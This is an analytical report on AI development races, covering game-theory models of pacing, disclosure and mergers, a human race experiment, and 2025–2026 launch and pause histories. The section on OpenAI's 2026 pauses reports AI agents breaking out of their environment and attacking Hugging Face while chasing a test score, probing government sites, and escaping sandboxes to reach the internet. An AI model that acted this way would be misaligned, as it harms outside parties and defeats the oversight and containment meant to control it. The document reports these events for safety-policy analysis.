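Developers usually finish a model some time before they release it, and their rivals can't see it in the meantime. If this lag is one year and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of six months' work at top speed. Its rival can then race too but can't close the gap.

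Fudenberg and Koh derive the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained. Suppose a year's work at top speed raises a firm's profit by about a fifth and lowers its rival's by about a tenth. Suppose also that safety knowledge advances half as fast, firms discount future profits at 15% a year, and the danger is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Under these assumptions, their formula gives the following limits.

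| Yearly rate of disaster when capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.2% | 5 months |
| 5.5% | 12 months |
| 6% | 26 months |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

At a danger of 5.5%, two firms could not sustain pacing if they kept their models secret for 18 months. They could if each let outsiders report its internal progress after three months, even if it released its models 15 months later. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an independent evaluator working inside the company, such as the research organization METR, could report this progress. A firm may want to reveal its progress because a rival that can check on it has less reason to race.

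Publishing undeployed capabilities makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the version of the model with a lag, racing remains an equilibrium at every level of danger. Two firms that expect each other to race will race, even if both would be better off pacing.

Neglecting rivals' responses is dangerous in this model because restraint depends on expecting rivals to respond. At a 5.5% level of danger, a firm that expected its rival to keep pacing no matter what would value racing about 1.8 times as much as pacing, so it would start racing however quickly its rival could see it. The same is true at any level of danger below 10%. Response neglect would therefore remove the restraint shown in the table, although it made the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model more careful.

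### Mergers

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results support mergers among AI developers, perhaps along with extra resources for those that remain. Gan's figures also support mergers, since going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. But Gan removes a lab's chips along with the lab, whereas a merged company would keep them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed, which is closer to what happens in a merger.

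In Choi and colleagues' model, a company that owned both systems would have no rival to beat to market and no rival's release to wait for, but it would still release too early if it paid too little for the harm it caused. They calculate that its incentives are right when its liability equals the total harm divided by one plus the ratio of consumers' benefit to profit. If an accident would cost society 4,000 and consumers gain 300 for every 100 of profit, the company should pay 1,000. Paying the full 4,000 would make it too cautious, because it would bear all the harm without receiving the consumers' benefit.

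These models leave out several drawbacks of mergers. Gan leaves out the higher prices that customers might pay, as do Choi and colleagues in their main analysis. Choi and colleagues also warn that when hospitals, banks and other services depend on a few AI systems, one flaw can disrupt them all. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, more teams reduced the risk when capability mattered much more than cutting corners.

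A careful public developer might achieve some of the same benefit without a merger. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the outcome depends on which developers enter as well as how many. Adding a government-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed can improve the outcome and make private firms more cautious.

### Disclosure

The effect of disclosure depends on whether rivals learn how a model works or only how capable it is. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability research at once, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because that research would speed up every lab. In practice, however, labs publish late, keep some findings to themselves and can't stop foreign competitors from using what they publish.

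Publishing methods could also bring in new developers. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open models and more computing power for academic researchers, partly to reduce the advantage of releasing first. Both measures would make it easier to start a lab, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results suggest that easier entry would make the race more dangerous. This conflict is absent from Gan's result only because complete and immediate publication removes the contest, however many labs there are. Partial publication could bring in more labs while still leaving them something to gain by hurrying.

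Fudenberg and Koh propose requiring developers to reveal only how capable their unreleased models are. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge usually makes teams less careful, but the teams in their model choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can wait to see whether its rival holds back and race later if it doesn't. AI developers can also respond to each other over years, which favors disclosure unless they expect the next model to decide who wins the race.

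Faster disclosure doesn't always help, even when firms can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. If firms trust each other only moderately, faster news can at first make them less willing to stop, because each loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when news travels faster still. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* raises the related worry that verifying AGI research slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end.

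### Common rules

Gan's main disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is about voluntary restraint. Gan argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because every lab would gain by breaking it. But the labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it, so they can't speed up to punish a lab that breaks its word. Fudenberg and Koh let labs respond this way and find that voluntary pacing can last. Gan's result therefore applies when labs can't watch each other or can't react in time, rather than to every voluntary pledge.

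Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on the strong assumptions that there are only two firms and that both know how dangerous the technology is and how far safety knowledge has advanced. Real developers disagree about the danger and about the state of safety knowledge. A lab that thinks its safety research is ahead may believe it is pacing while its rivals think it is racing. An agreed test of when a model is safe enough to develop further would help, even if nobody enforced it.

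A common rule also needs monitoring because, as Gan points out, a lab can still gain by secretly going faster. Voluntary pacing fails when the danger to the firms' own profits is too low, no matter how open they are. A binding rule could still be worthwhile in that case, because a disaster would also harm many people who own no share in any lab.

Competition law may make a common rule harder to reach. Gan notes that even the accord's meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and suggests distinguishing limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. Mergers would also need regulatory approval, and they are much harder to reverse than a rule.

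Competitor neglect changes which of these remedies is likely to work. In all three models where undercounting rivals slowed developers down, telling them they have more rivals than they thought would make them less careful. Showing them that rivals will match them, whether they slow down or speed up, would help the firm considering a commitment and the two firms trying to pace. A disclosure scheme could do both at once, so its designers would need to know which mistake developers are making.

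## What a race experiment and release histories show about safety margins

The race models assume that developers respond to rivals in whatever way serves them best. One laboratory experiment has tested how people actually respond, and AI companies' release histories are a longer but messier record of what they did when a competitor was close.

### A race between pairs of strangers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player with the most steps won 100 points,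 worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

An Unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one in each round, whatever the other player did. But it raised the risk of a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. That risk grew in proportion to the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90% if every move was Unsafe. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, just as only the winner's precautions matter in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

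The first three columns of results below give a player's average earnings in points, calculated from these rules for a race of the expected length, nine rounds. The last column shows how often players chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 64% |
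| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 | 56% |

A single Unsafe move is tempting because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. If both players always choose Unsafe, they lose most of their earnings at the two higher risk levels. At the 10% risk level, they earn slightly more than if both had been careful, so players at that level had no shared reason for restraint.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that players' taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Players in a 10% version, added later, did choose Unsafe more often. But the researchers ran the three versions at different times instead of randomly assigning people to them, and South Africans made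 up 69% of players in the 10% version, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Once the analysis controlled for nationality and other differences between the groups, the maximum risk had no statistically significant effect.

### What the players reacted to

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They had not planned these analyses, so the results are better treated as suggestions than as tests.

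Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next, a rival's Unsafe move would raise that chance to an estimated 65% or so. Part of this link may arise because a habitually reckless player provokes her rival into taking risks, so the rival's moves appear to predict hers. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure fell to 57% and the effect was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

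The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, players tended to be more cautious when ahead. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would do so about 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After choosing Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe, players were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were ahead.

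To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han use a model in which some players copy their rival's last move. If two copiers start with the same move, whether Safe or Unsafe, they repeat it for the whole race. The model fits the data best if players also behave fairly randomly. It may explain how one early shortcut could affect the rest of a race, but Fernández Domingos and Han built it after seeing how people played.

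### A developer that wrongly thinks it leads

The players could see each other's steps, earnings, risk and last move, so they all knew who was ahead. Drawing any conclusion about competitor neglect from the experiment therefore requires assuming that people would react to a false belief about their position as the players reacted to their true position.

On that assumption, a developer that thought it was one step ahead but was really one step behind would choose Unsafe 43% of the time instead of 57%, if both companies had been careful so far. It would lose this extra caution when it learned the truth. If it had already taken a shortcut, the mistake might not make it more careful. A developer that overlooked a rival's shortcuts would also miss the strongest prompt in the experiment to take its own. It would be more dangerous for a developer to believe wrongly that its rival had taken shortcuts,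 because this could start a round of copying that neither intended.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a lead has the same effect in races with no finish line. The further ahead the front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. In the experiment, being first was worth almost everything. They add that a race to the bottom is unlikely if being first is worth little, since companies that enter later can learn from the leader's research.

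A small change to the design would directly test the effect of mistaken beliefs. The experimenters could hide the rival's progress for five rounds, pay players to guess it, and then reveal it. If surprise matters, players who had wrongly thought they were ahead should then become less careful than players who had known their position all along. Nobody appears to have run this version.

### The chatbot launches of February 2023

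Microsoft and Google both hurried to launch chatbots after ChatGPT's success, and both knew a lot about each other's plans. Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, one day before Microsoft presented its new Bing chatbot. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that week that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". He evidently expected and welcomed Google's response, which is the opposite of response neglect.

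It is less clear what testing either company gave up. Microsoft had tried its chatbot on users in India and elsewhere before the launch. Within days, people found that it could turn hostile in long conversations, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. That April, The New York Times reported that a Microsoft executive had told colleagues it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to offer a new kind of product wins in the long run because it started first.

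Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google employees who tried Bard before its release had urged the company not to launch it, and that one called it "a pathological liar". The manager in charge of reviewing the risks reportedly overruled staff who thought Bard wasn't ready. Google, which had offered Bard to the public in March as an experiment, responded that responsible development was still a priority. Most of the people who described the launch as hasty were employees who disagreed with it, and the assurances of care came from Google itself.

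Google neglected its competitors until ChatGPT's success surprised it, and then hurried while its managers watched them closely. An outsider who saw only Bard's launch would conclude that the company was obsessed with its rivals, though it might have seemed to ignore them the year before.

### Testing time at OpenAI

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a launch timed around a competitor's event. OpenAI presented the model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported two months later that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into one week, and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to get ahead of Google's conference. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting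 corners.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities. Some testers had less than a week with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. One GPT-4 tester said some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had automated many of its tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The evaluator METR wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

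Both explanations could be true, since automation lets a company run the same number of tests in less time. But faster tests don't help with dangers that people find only by using a model for weeks. One would need to know which kinds of tests OpenAI dropped, as well as how many days it saved, to tell how much its safety margin shrank.

OpenAI's reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 comes closest to the pattern in which a developer neglects a rival, is surprised, and then rushes. Altman publicly attributed a schedule change to R1's release, writing on social media that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He did not say which releases he meant or whether testing suffered, and OpenAI had already promised one of the models it released that week. OpenAI also had some warning, because DeepSeek had published an earlier version of its reasoning model in November.

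### Late safety documents

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card or model card describing its tests and known dangers. In 2025, companies published several of these cards late.

| Model | First release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | February 25 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | 22 days |
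| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | 42 days |

The first three cases have explanations other than reckless hurry. OpenAI first offered deep research only to its highest-paying subscribers and published the card when it extended access. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and needed no card. These explanations also show that the word "release" is flexible, since a company under pressure can give customers a model when it wants and count the official launch from a later date.

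A company that published its document late may still have run the tests, but outsiders had no way to check for the first three to six weeks after release, when a rival would most want to know how careful the company had been. A rival that assumes the tests were skipped may then cut its own testing, even if the company ran them all.

### Clauses about what rivals do

Several developers' safety policies take their rivals' actions into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that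 it would revise the framework.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar footnote. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to TIME, dropped a promise not to train models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It now promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

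Clauses like these are evidence against undercounting, because a company that ignored its competitors would have no reason to write them. They also make precautions depend on how well the company judges those competitors. Under Anthropic's promise, leaders would delay when the policy didn't require it if they ranked their company too high, and go ahead when it did require a delay if they ranked it too low. Under OpenAI's clause, the danger is underrating a rival's safeguards. If a rival's card arrives six weeks late, a developer could think the rival has no safeguards.

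A reasonable defense of the clauses is that one company's restraint may protect nobody if another has already released a dangerous system. That defense is weaker for accidents than for misuse. A criminal who can already use one unguarded model gains little from another, but each additional model that might escape its developer's control adds a new danger.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their intended environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. On August 7, OpenAI decided that an unreleased model called Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and told Axios it was slowing the model's release.

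OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company suspended reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and continued with smaller ones. It also began monitoring more of its models' activity, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing once a model reached the critical level.

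OpenAI's statement cites security and alignment and does not mention competitors. Its closest rival, Anthropic, was not slowing down. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. If companies always matched a rival's lack of restraint, OpenAI would have carried on.

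The pause was too short to show how much ground OpenAI would have been willing to lose. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, just 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Three days after the release, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI had not published its original release date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how long the slowdown delayed it, if at all.

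Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its own pace by early September. It may have been responding to OpenAI's restraint, just as players in the experiment became more careful after a rival chose Safe. But Anthropic also knew what had happened at Hugging Face and had found similar, less severe incidents involving its own models, so both companies may have been reacting to the same danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions.

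OpenAI paused training again in late September. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different trigger, a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed four weeks later, after building offline training environments and setting its strongest models to attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists ways out that those models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

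The second pause is better evidence of a real safety margin than the first. It lasted longer, OpenAI set no end date, and the company used the time to find weaknesses that might otherwise have remained during the next training run. But like the first, it followed a public embarrassment, when lawmakers and customers were watching. A company might slow down under those conditions even if it would never do so unprompted.

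### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

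Amodei had clearly thought about competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his comment that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He therefore considered six weeks a very substantial delay. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead.

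The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, put the effect much lower. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calculates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most progress toward dangerous capabilities does too.

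Amodei's figure concerns how long Anthropic will wait for its next model, while Lifland's concerns how long the world will wait for dangerous ones. A company can add six weeks of security work to its safety margin without slowing the field much. But if the delay sets Anthropic back by only a few days of progress, it is weak evidence of what the company would do when caution would set it back much more. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier. One is that a company loses little by holding back when its rivals don't, and this delay seems to meet it.

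One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was about to use its computing power for their later training anyway. In that case, the six weeks would have set it back very little. Another pointed out that safety problems had already delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn. OpenAI's pause from late September had lasted about four weeks, and its shorter one in the summer had delayed part of its training by another two. A developer that sees its main rival held up has less to lose by waiting, so even a voluntary delay can result from watching competitors closely.

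Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that may matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping to the rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to each new model, but it remains modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

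### Neglect or close attention

Most of the hurried releases seem to reflect close attention to rivals. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before a Google conference whose date it knew, and Nadella expected Google to respond to Bing. Altman announced he was changing OpenAI's schedule because of DeepSeek. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 lab employees likewise wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

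A company can watch its rivals closely and still misjudge what it will gain by beating them. OpenAI's GPT-4o launch took attention away from Google's conference, but launching a day earlier brought no obvious lasting advantage. Executives may overrate being first because they overlook that the rival will release its own model the next day and a better one a few months later. This would be response neglect. None of the published accounts shows what the executives expected to gain, so these cases can't settle whether they made this error.

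The slowdowns are also ambiguous. They count against the claim that competition always reduces precautions, but the companies themselves treat competition as a strong force. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) commits Anthropic to only one of three steps, giving outside evaluators continuing access to its work. The second step, limiting the speed of progress, would require the other companies to join. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed any pause, arguing that China would not pause. If American restraint made Chinese restraint more likely, as in the experiment, he too would be overlooking a response, but nothing so far shows that it would have that effect.

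### Dates that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a list of dates for every major model: when the developer finished training it, when inside and outside testers first got access, when the developer planned to release it, and when it did. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it about seven months later, in March 2023. Microsoft was already using the model in Bing five weeks before the announcement, so the time between training and release depends on what counts as release. For most later models, outsiders know only the release date.

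Researchers could then compare these dates with rivals' launches. It matters whether a developer could have known about a launch in advance.

| Developer's attitude | When a rival has announced a launch in advance | When a rival's launch is a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Watches rivals closely | Cuts testing before the launch | Cuts testing afterward |
| Neglects rivals until they act | Cuts testing only afterward | Cuts testing afterward |
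| Feels no pressure from rivals | Keeps to its plan | Keeps to its plan |

Separating the first two attitudes requires launches whose dates were known in advance, unlike surprise launches such as R1. GPT-4o, which OpenAI rushed out before Google's conference, fits the first attitude, but one case proves little. If a release on a random day had a 10% chance of falling within two days of a rival's launch, we would expect two of 20 releases to do so by coincidence, and six or more would do so only about 1% of the time. Releases also cluster because companies all avoid late December and like to have something new to show at conferences, so researchers would have to compare the clustering of AI releases with that of other kinds of software.

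Comparing planned with actual testing time for the same model would be more informative than comparing testing times across models. A small update needs fewer tests than a new generation, and automated tests take less time than manual ones, so a fall from six months to one week between two models may not show that the developer rushed. If a developer planned 60 days of tests for one model and allowed 35 after a rival announced a launch, neither difference would explain the 25-day cut. Researchers would also have to include releases that companies postponed, or they would find only the cases in which testing shrank.

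Anthropic has promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and they could record these dates as they occur. Before each release, they could also ask managers to predict when the next rival model will come out, how good it will be, and how the rival will react to their release. The dates are enough to show that a developer hurried because of a competitor, but checking whether it judged the competitor correctly requires the predictions.
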